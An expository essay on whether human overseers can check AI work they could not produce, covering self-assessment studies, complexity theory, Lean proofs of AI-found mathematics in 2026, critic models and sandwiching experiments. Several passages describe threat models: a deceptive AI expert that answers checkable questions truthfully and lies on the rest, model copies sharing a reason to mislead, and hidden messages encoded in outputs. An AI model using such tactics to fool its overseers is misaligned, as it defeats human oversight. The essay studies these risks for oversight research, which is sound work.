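A few weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited students from the top and bottom quarters to mark five tests that other students had taken. The weaker students marked less accurately. All the markers then estimated their own standing again. The strongest students raised their estimates, apparently because they had assumed that others were doing as well as they were. The weakest did not lower their estimates, even though they had seen better answers than their own. Kruger and Dunning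 argued that recognising correct grammar takes the same knowledge as writing it.

Critics have argued that much of the gap between scores and self-estimates is a statistical artefact. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did and everyone guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter, whose average is 87.5, will underestimate themselves by more than 20. This looks much like the pattern Kruger and Dunning reported, even though the weak students in this example are no worse at judging themselves than the strong ones. In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a related argument based on regression towards the mean and people's general tendency to think they are above average. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski analysed intelligence scores with methods designed to avoid this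 problem and found little sign of the Kruger-Dunning effect. But in 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths reported, from much larger samples, that weak performers were less able to tell whether their answers were correct.

The marking exercise is less open to this criticism because it also measured how well students judged other people's work. But it involved fewer than twenty students in each group, and they saw answers without explanations, a condition in which Claidière and colleagues found that correct answers spread poorly. Kruger and Dunning's final experiment suggests that explanation can help. They gave some students a short lesson in the logic of the selection task, and the weakest of them then judged their earlier answers much more realistically.

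### Reading a proof

A mathematical proof contains its own explanation, so a valid one should be relatively easy to recognise. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four short arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Only one was a valid proof.

One argument began by assuming that n = 3m, which is what it was supposed to prove. Another wrote n² as n·n = 3x and went straight to the conclusion that 3 divides n. To see what is missing, replace 3 with 4. It is true that 6·6 = 4·9, but 4 does not divide 6. The step works for 3 because 3 is a prime number, and a proof has to use that fact or find some other route. For example, any n that is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and squaring gives

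(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and (3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1.

Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is.

At first the students' judgments were right slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing. They tended to check the algebra line by line and overlook whether the argument as a whole proved the theorem. During the interviews they reread the arguments and reflected on them, and by the end about four fifths of their judgments were correct, although nobody had taught them how to spot the mistakes. So they could already recognise most of the errors but had not read carefully enough at first. However, the study was very small, and being asked about the same argument again may have made the students suspect that something was wrong with it.

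More training does not always bring agreement. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock showed 109 research mathematicians a short calculus argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x. The argument took the usual formula for the integral of xᵏ, which fails when k is −1, and let k approach −1. The conclusion is correct, but the argument assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit.

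Most of the mathematicians judged the argument invalid, but a substantial minority accepted it. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, most did not change their minds. They were surely able to follow the objection, so they seem to have had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out. The mathematicians did not meet Laughlin and Ellis's first condition, agreement on the system of ideas, and greater ability would not change that.

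### A novice, two experts and the possibility of deception

People who cannot check an argument are in the position of Goldman's novice, who must choose between two experts making incompatible claims. Some philosophers have called trust in an expert blind, because the novice does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that the novice may still have good reasons to think that one expert has better reasons than the other. He described five kinds of evidence the novice could use and thought that track records might be the best.

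A novice can check an expert's track record because some claims become easier to verify with time. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such claims right must know something the novice does not. When a problem has countless possible answers, as landing the first spacecraft on the moon did, solving it is even stronger evidence, because nobody is likely to guess correctly.

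Goldman was mainly concerned with experts who might be ignorant or biased, and mentioned lying only briefly. AI systems may be deliberately deceptive, which makes a good track record much less reassuring, because it is evidence that an expert knows the answers but not that the expert will always give them. A deceptive expert can tell the truth about everything the novice will later be able to check and lie about the rest. The record remains useful only if the expert can't tell which answers someone will check. Credentials have the same weakness, since examiners mostly certify what people know.

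Agreement among experts depends on their independence. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. In his analysis, the strength of two experts' agreement on a claim H is the product of two ratios:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)

× P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

Suppose the novice starts with 50% confidence in H, and expert X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. X's testimony raises the novice's confidence to 80%. A second expert, Y, who is equally reliable and fully independent would raise it to about 94%. But if Y copies X, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the novice should stay at 80%, however many others also copy X. Even if Y doesn't always copy X, Y's agreement adds nothing if Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false. Agreement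 among several copies of one AI model could easily add no evidence beyond the first copy's answer, since they may share the same mistakes or the same reason to mislead.

Evidence about experts' interests is more valuable when the experts might be deceptive. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But a novice can use this kind of evidence only if the interests are visible and differ between the experts. A bias that everyone in a field shares is very hard for an outsider to detect. Even when only one expert has a reason to lie, the other may still be wrong.

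A novice who judges arguments indirectly, by noticing which expert leaves points unanswered, can be fooled by a deceptive expert who answers every point. Because the novice cannot tell a good reply from a bad one, even nonsense might help the deceiver win. Direct justification is much less vulnerable to deception. Someone who has verified every premise of a deductive argument and followed every step does not need to trust the person who offered it, just as the Paris students did not need to know who had written the argument about the bat and ball. An argument that weighs evidence is more vulnerable, because an expert can mislead with true statements by leaving out the facts that point the other way. A second expert may supply those facts, which is one reason researchers have tested human judges of AI debates.

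According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors thought it extremely unpromising for novices to assess the disputed issue themselves, because experts are so much better trained. But novices who rely on appearances of expertise instead can be deceived, which gives them more reason to look for parts of the argument that they can check themselves.

### When recognition outruns production

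People can often recognise good reasoning they could not have produced if they lack the idea but already have the concepts needed to test it. The steps must also be few enough for them to check every one, a requirement that complexity theory makes precise for some problems. If a wrong answer is tempting, someone must be able to show them why it is wrong. They also need time to reread the argument, and they must share its author's standard of correctness.

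Errors may be easier to recognise than correct answers. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required inferring a general rule. The groups did only as well as the second-best individual at recognising correct hypotheses, but as well as the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. The task probably explains part of this, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, while many supporting examples may still leave several rules possible.

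An overseer therefore can't tell whether these conditions hold by how convinced they feel. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the problem so that a familiar argument no longer works, as Trouche and colleagues did with Paul and Linda, and seeing whether the judge still accepts it. A judge who accepts the argument in both versions was not responding to its logic in the first.

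## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Judges who rely on how convincing an argument feels can be fooled, but this is unlikely when they can check the answer directly. For example, anyone who can add can confirm that 204 solves the house-number puzzle. Computer scientists have a theory of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however hard they are to find, and people who hope to oversee more capable AI systems often appeal to it. The theory helps them only if enough of an AI system's work resembles these problems.

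### P and NP

Suppose a courier has eight parcels weighing 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 82 kilograms and wants to load two identical vans with exactly the same weight. One solution is to put 23, 37, 58 and 82 in one van and the rest in the other. Checking this takes two sums, each of which comes to 200, but finding it could take much longer. There are 128 ways to divide eight parcels between the vans, and each extra parcel doubles the number. With sixty parcels there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ ways. A computer that tried a billion a second would need eighteen years to get through them, though checking a proposed loading would still take only two sums.

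Cleverer methods can avoid trying every way to divide the parcels, but the textbook ones all take exponentially longer on the hardest cases as both the number of parcels and the number of digits in their weights grow.

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require, and classifies problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method always solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a fixed method can check in polynomial time. When the true answer is "no", the method must reject every proposed certificate. The problem of deciding whether a set of parcels has an equal loading is in NP, and any equal loading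 is a certificate.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve a problem quickly does not need a certificate. Whether NP contains any other problems is an open question, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Most computer scientists believe it does (P ≠ NP). The parcel problem is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would lead to one for every other problem in NP. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every case of the parcel problem.

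### What P ≠ NP would mean for a human judge

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that a checker with limited time can reliably confirm solutions to some problems that no fast method can always solve. That would be encouraging for overseers, but people often draw stronger conclusions from P ≠ NP.

The conjecture is about how the work for the hardest cases grows as problems get larger, so an overseer can't learn anything from it about one particular question. Many large parcel problems are easy to solve, and a check that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial although nobody could carry it out even for small n.

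It also concerns only "yes" answers. A courier can prove that an equal loading exists by showing one. If the courier claims that none exists, there may be a simple reason, such as an odd total weight, but otherwise confirming the claim may take a very long search. Most complexity theorists suspect that "no" answers to problems like this have no short certificates in general, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle this conjecture. Many claims about safety take this negative form, for example that no input will make a program crash or that nothing in a plan is harmful. In theory, a checker could overcome this limit by listening to two opposed experts argue, which would let the checker judge a larger class of problems called PSPACE.

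Finally, the checker in the theory never makes a mistake, so it rejects every wrong loading, however well someone argues for it. But the undergraduates who judged the Seldens' four arguments about multiples of 3 did no better than guessing at first, although each argument was short enough to check. Complexity theory counts the steps in a check, so it can't predict how often a person will misjudge or skip one.

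### Writing a program that stops

All this assumes that the problem is in NP. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people believe checking is easier than finding because they think about NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. In his view, these problems support only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

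His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program halts. Suppose such a method, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about that program. Even short programs can be hard to judge. For example, a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes will halt only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false.

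Several commenters thought the comparison unfair because the writer may choose any program that halts, while the checker has to handle every program that anyone could submit. In practice, an overseer needs to check only the instance at hand and can refuse anything unclear. One commenter compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof that it does.

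Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when an adversary chooses the instance. A dishonest author will search for a program that looks perfectly acceptable but isn't, so asking the author to try again when a program looks doubtful offers little protection.

How much this matters depends on the rule for accepting work. Suppose the overseer accepts only programs without loops or recursion. Every such program halts, so no adversary can exploit the rule, but it also excludes most useful programs. Turing's result implies that any method that always gives an answer and never approves a program that runs forever must reject some programs that halt. An overseer who approves whatever looks fine will reject less good work but has no guarantee against a deceptive author.

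The commenter with the sand pile pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answered that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything, and that if missing an error in a paper carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

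Software was the most informative case. Showing that a program has no security flaws is very hard, because a defender has to examine every weak spot while an attacker can concentrate on one. But confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easy. Wentworth's critic looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases, so having seen none is weak evidence that they are rare. The critic suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system, whether or not anyone followed the explanation.

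But another commenter pointed out that an overseer could fix every flaw an AI system reports and still not know whether any remain.

### Solving the cube and doing nothing else

The same gap exists in Yudkowsky's example of the Rubik's Cube program that might also send out mobile-phone signals. He called the difficulty "X-and-only-X". Here X is solving the cube, and "only X" means doing nothing else.

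One successful list of moves shows that the program solved a particular cube, but showing that it never transmits requires ruling out transmission for every cube and in all circumstances. Testing helps little if the program's author made the signal rare. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so if the program transmits on only one of them, a million random tests have roughly a 2 in 100 trillion chance of finding it.

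A developer can sometimes avoid the question by limiting what the program can do. Someone worried about radio signals could run it inside a metal enclosure and let out only the moves. One of Wentworth's commenters gave the example of websites, most of which don't let users post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because people can easily write harmless HTML but have trouble telling whether a given piece of HTML is harmless. The sites offer a simpler format that users can do less harm with.

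These measures work only against dangers that someone has thought of. The program could still encode a message in the solution it chooses, because a scrambled cube has an enormous number of solutions.

### Conditions for easy checking

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed as a law that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He gave five conditions. Everyone must agree on what a good solution is. Checking a solution must take no more than a few seconds, and people must be able to check many at once. The result of the check must closely match the solution's real quality. The check should also rank solutions from better to worse, though Wei noted that developers can work around a pass-or-fail check by averaging over many examples.

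One task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Anyone can check a proposed answer by confirming that the eleven fit and measuring the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei described as a very clever form of guess-and-check, has made progress on problems like this by optimising a score.

Other tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but learning whether the diet would make them healthier would take years. Wei added that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it. But someone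 has to make sure the key is right and the tests cover what matters.

Wei supported his law by observing that AI systems have mastered most proposed benchmarks. He also observed that benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence, because popular benchmarks mostly leave out the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress. One of his examples is also harder to check than he suggests. He wrote that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson can see only that the photographs load, not whether the site leaks passwords. Training on the layperson's verdict would therefore produce a site that loads photographs but might still leak passwords.

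### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics comes closest to meeting Wei's conditions when a machine can check the proof. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, in 2013. The author writes definitions, a theorem, and a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone understands it. An author can leave a gap to fill later by writing "sorry" in its place, so anyone can find unproved steps by searching for that word.

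In Lean, the theorem that puzzled the Seldens' students looks like this:

theorem three_dvd (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n ^ 2) : 3 ∣ n

Here n is a natural number, h is the assumption that 3 divides n², and the part after the last colon is the conclusion that 3 divides n. A faithful translation of any of the three invalid arguments would fail because it would contain a step the rules don't allow.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that 204 is the only answer to the house-number puzzle, and writes that for all natural numbers n and x, if n < 50, n > 500 and 2x² = n(n + 1), then x = 204. The inequality signs are reversed. No number is both below 50 and above 500, so the statement covers no cases and has a very short valid proof, which would work equally well with 205 in place of 204.

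Such mistakes do happen. Developers test AI systems on miniF2F, a collection of formally stated mathematics problems, and Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a version with corrected statements. The checking software may also contain errors. According to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, a public comparison of independent proof checkers was introduced in 2026, as was Comparator, a tool that exports Lean proofs and checks them again separately.

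### Formal proofs of results that AI systems found

In 2026 AI systems began to find new mathematics regularly, and some of it came with Lean proofs. Lean FRO's chronology includes a February proof of Fel's conjecture by the company Axiom and an April proof, found with an OpenAI model, about Ramsey numbers. In September GPT-6 Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 186 apart, also with a Lean proof. The chronology also lists formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the best packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, but people had found those results long before, and the AI systems translated and completed known arguments.

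A computer can check a formal proof that is too long for any person to read. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July an AI system, with help from people, had written a formal proof of the result that was 1.2 million lines long. Nobody needs to read those lines to trust the result, provided that the statement they prove is the right one.

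OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten more results in August. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each. The computing needed to find all ten would have cost a customer about $2,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) adds that the Lean files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

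Checking is much slower without a formal proof. In February, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

However, a formal proof does not always settle whether the accompanying paper is right. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that finding the solution took about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

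Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the written proof does not match the Lean code. At one point the written proof controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. At another, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

They used a school-level example to explain how this can happen. The polynomial

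p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², which give −1 at x = 0 where p(0) is 1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it may repair a mistake or switch to another argument, and Lean has no way to compare the result with the original.

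Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the written proof, which is what mathematicians will read if they want to learn the method.

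The researchers also argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's example, this result is about all possible texts, so it does not determine how hard it is to compare one paper with one Lean file. They completed two such comparisons by hand, but describe the work as delicate and highly time-consuming.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

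On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with a public repository that groups them into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each selected result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

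About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 results had Lean proofs and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

The first correction came within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. A Lean check of the argument would have caught such an error. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims and assumptions. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre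 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the sign error.

Confirmation is slower. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists three of the most striking claims: a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science; a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s; and a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Mathematicians had not confirmed any of the three when the manuscripts came out. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about how to release the work had not endorsed the findings either.

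Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which were still more than half of the total when Infobae reported his views on 29 November. Mathematicians had barely begun to read the results when he made these predictions.

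Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, and he expected mathematicians to take time to accept the work. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the list of abstracts, which ran to roughly forty pages, overwhelming.

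Poor writing made checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was more positive about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard considered the release the start of a new era for mathematics.

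Checking these manuscripts takes longer than producing them, the reverse of what most people expect. The model needed a few hours of computing for a typical result, while experts usually take months or years to review a major one. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have first announced the results that had Lean proofs, to give readers a place to start. Sutherland wanted the company to also publish the problems that the model had failed to solve. Including incorrect proofs that the model had wrongly labeled correct would make this record especially useful, because readers could then estimate how much to trust an unchecked proof.

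Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to confirm that each formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For the written proof to be useful, someone has to check that it is sound too. Specialists also have to establish whether the result is new and important.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a standard NP problem, setting many variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. It implies that in the worst case the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the disproof is correct, the gap between finding solutions and checking them is smaller than most researchers assumed. P and NP could still be different, because a running time can grow more slowly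 than an exponential and still faster than any polynomial.

The third result was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. OpenAI kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, so other mathematicians cannot check it yet.

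### Stating what is wanted outside mathematics

Engineers also use formal proof for software. Lean FRO's examples include Microsoft verifying cryptographic algorithms and Amazon verifying a system that controls who may access what. In these cases, engineers prove that the program meets a specification, a formal description of what it should do.

A developer could formally prove that the Rubik's Cube program solves all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions without testing any of them. Proving that it does nothing else is harder, because the developer first has to describe formally everything the program could do. Most descriptions of a computer treat its memory as a list of numbers and leave out the radio waves that the hardware gives off. The program that transmits by radio and the one that doesn't may both satisfy a specification based on such a description, and the proof checker's kernel would accept a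 proof for either.

Much of what people want from AI systems, such as sound medical advice or an honest summary, has no specification that a proof could use. Researchers also disagree about how far work on AI alignment could be checked. An overseer in these areas has to judge the work directly or get help judging it.

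## Judging with the help of a single AI assistant

When no proof checker can determine whether an answer is right, a human overseer can ask another AI model, called a critic, to look for mistakes in it. The critic points out a possible flaw, and the overseer decides only whether that flaw is real.

Suppose an AI system writes a program that identifies leap years by testing only whether the year is divisible by 4. A reviewer who tries 2024 and 2025 gets the right result both times and may approve it. A critic suggests trying 1900. The program outputs "leap year", but a calendar for 1900 shows 28 days in February, because century years are leap years only if divisible by 400. The reviewer did not have to know that rule or think of trying a century year to find the error.

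Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that evaluation is generally easier than generation. His examples were spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers who can choose a smartphone they could not build. He accepted exceptions, such as codes that are much easier to write than to break. Critique depends only on the narrower claim that a flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find.

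### Model-written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise short summaries. Models wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others, and people wrote a third set with deliberate flaws. Evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and co-author Jan Leike reported that the critiques helped with all three kinds of summary.

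Leike also recommended a general way to measure such help. A researcher takes a real answer, inserts a subtle flaw, and shows evaluators either the original or the altered version, with or without a critic. Since the researcher knows where the flaw is, no expert has to mark the results. An audience member objected that evaluators might detect the tampering rather than the mistake. Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out, especially if one AI system inserts the flaw and a similar one looks for it.

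In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code rather than summaries. Contractors created the training examples by inserting bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describing each bug as a reviewer would. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

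However, the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Some false alarms are easy to dismiss. If the critic reports that the leap-year program fails for 2000, the reviewer can check the program's answer against a calendar. A more obscure false alarm might take an hour to investigate, or might lead the reviewer to make an unnecessary fix to a working program. Contractors who used the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so in that experiment people contributed mainly by filtering the critic's reports.

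Filtering out a critic's false alarms can be a lot of work when most programs have no bugs. Suppose 10 programs in 100 contain a bug, and the critic flags 9 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 good ones. Two thirds of its reports are false alarms, although it is right about 81 of the 100 programs. A reviewer who learns to expect false alarms may start dismissing real bugs too.

### Whether the critic found the right flaw

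A critic can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. Someone who rejects the leap-year program because it contains no comments reaches the right verdict, but would approve the same mistake in a program with comments. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measures this with five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several specialist fields, including the invented language Lojban. Experts had confirmed which solutions were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, identified the mistake. The researchers asked models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it.

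Models that were equally good at detecting flawed solutions were not always equally good at naming the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but it was worse at naming the flaw. On difficult medical questions, the best model named the flaw in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a clinician. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinician, who worked alone but was judged against a standard set by several clinicians. Another language model marked the answers by deciding whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

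The hardest cases were arguments that correctly classified a Python program as right or wrong but gave a faulty explanation. The best model found the fault in 40% of these cases, and human programmers found it in 26%. The human score may be low partly because of disagreement about what the main fault was. Still, a correct conclusion seems to make people and models less likely to notice bad reasoning. An overseer who wants to trust a system's reasoning on new problems needs to catch such cases.

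These results also cast doubt on an assumption behind critique, that a competent person will recognise most real flaws once a model points them out. Researchers could assume this in 2022, but if models can now find medical errors that a clinician misses, the clinician may also have trouble telling whether a reported error is real.

### The first sandwiching experiment

A person can also question an AI assistant directly instead of waiting for it to criticise something. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, in the first sandwiching experiment. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists mostly of school, university and professional exam questions. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

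The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers left out one person from each group who had scored far above the others unaided and beaten the model, because the design requires overseers who know less than the model.

| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
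|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, choosing the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants developed several ways of testing the assistant. They asked for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early on. They asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the assistant's memory in between, and looked for contradictions. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it.

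The participants also became more confident than their accuracy justified. On the exam questions, when their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Someone overseeing a model that is better than any expert would not get that feedback.

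### Evaluators who already trust the model

It is unclear how much questioning the assistant helped participants. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who sent the assistant more messages were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this does not show that questioning did harm. But the researchers suggested that participants might have done well simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the assistant's when they didn't.

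A rough calculation supports them. Suppose participants knew the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. Their unaided score of 57.2% gives

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572,

so k is about 0.43. If they instead copied the model whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The model may well have been less accurate on the questions they didn't know, which would leave some room for skilful questioning, but the result does not require any. On the stories, the same calculation gives about 72%, less than the 76.8% that participants achieved, so looking up quotations may have helped there.

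People can fill gaps in a model's knowledge only while they know things it doesn't. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban that most participants would know little about. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time.

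Half of them had also read arguments by the model for both options. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, though it helped when the model's original answer was wrong. Participants gave 72 correct answers in such cases, 40 of them in conversations where they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together useful information. A model that was consistently wrong, or good at deceiving people, would contradict itself less often.

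In a second study, 106 freelancers had more time and access to the internet. For each of 48 questions, they recorded their initial view, read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it. The group that also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up scored 73%, the group that didn't scored 74%, and ten other people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers scored 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, but the group was too small to show that seeing them was harmful.

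On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and this was true even of those promised $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a wrong legal answer may cite three real rules but misapply one. Someone who looks up each rule and finds that it exists may feel that the research has confirmed the conclusion.

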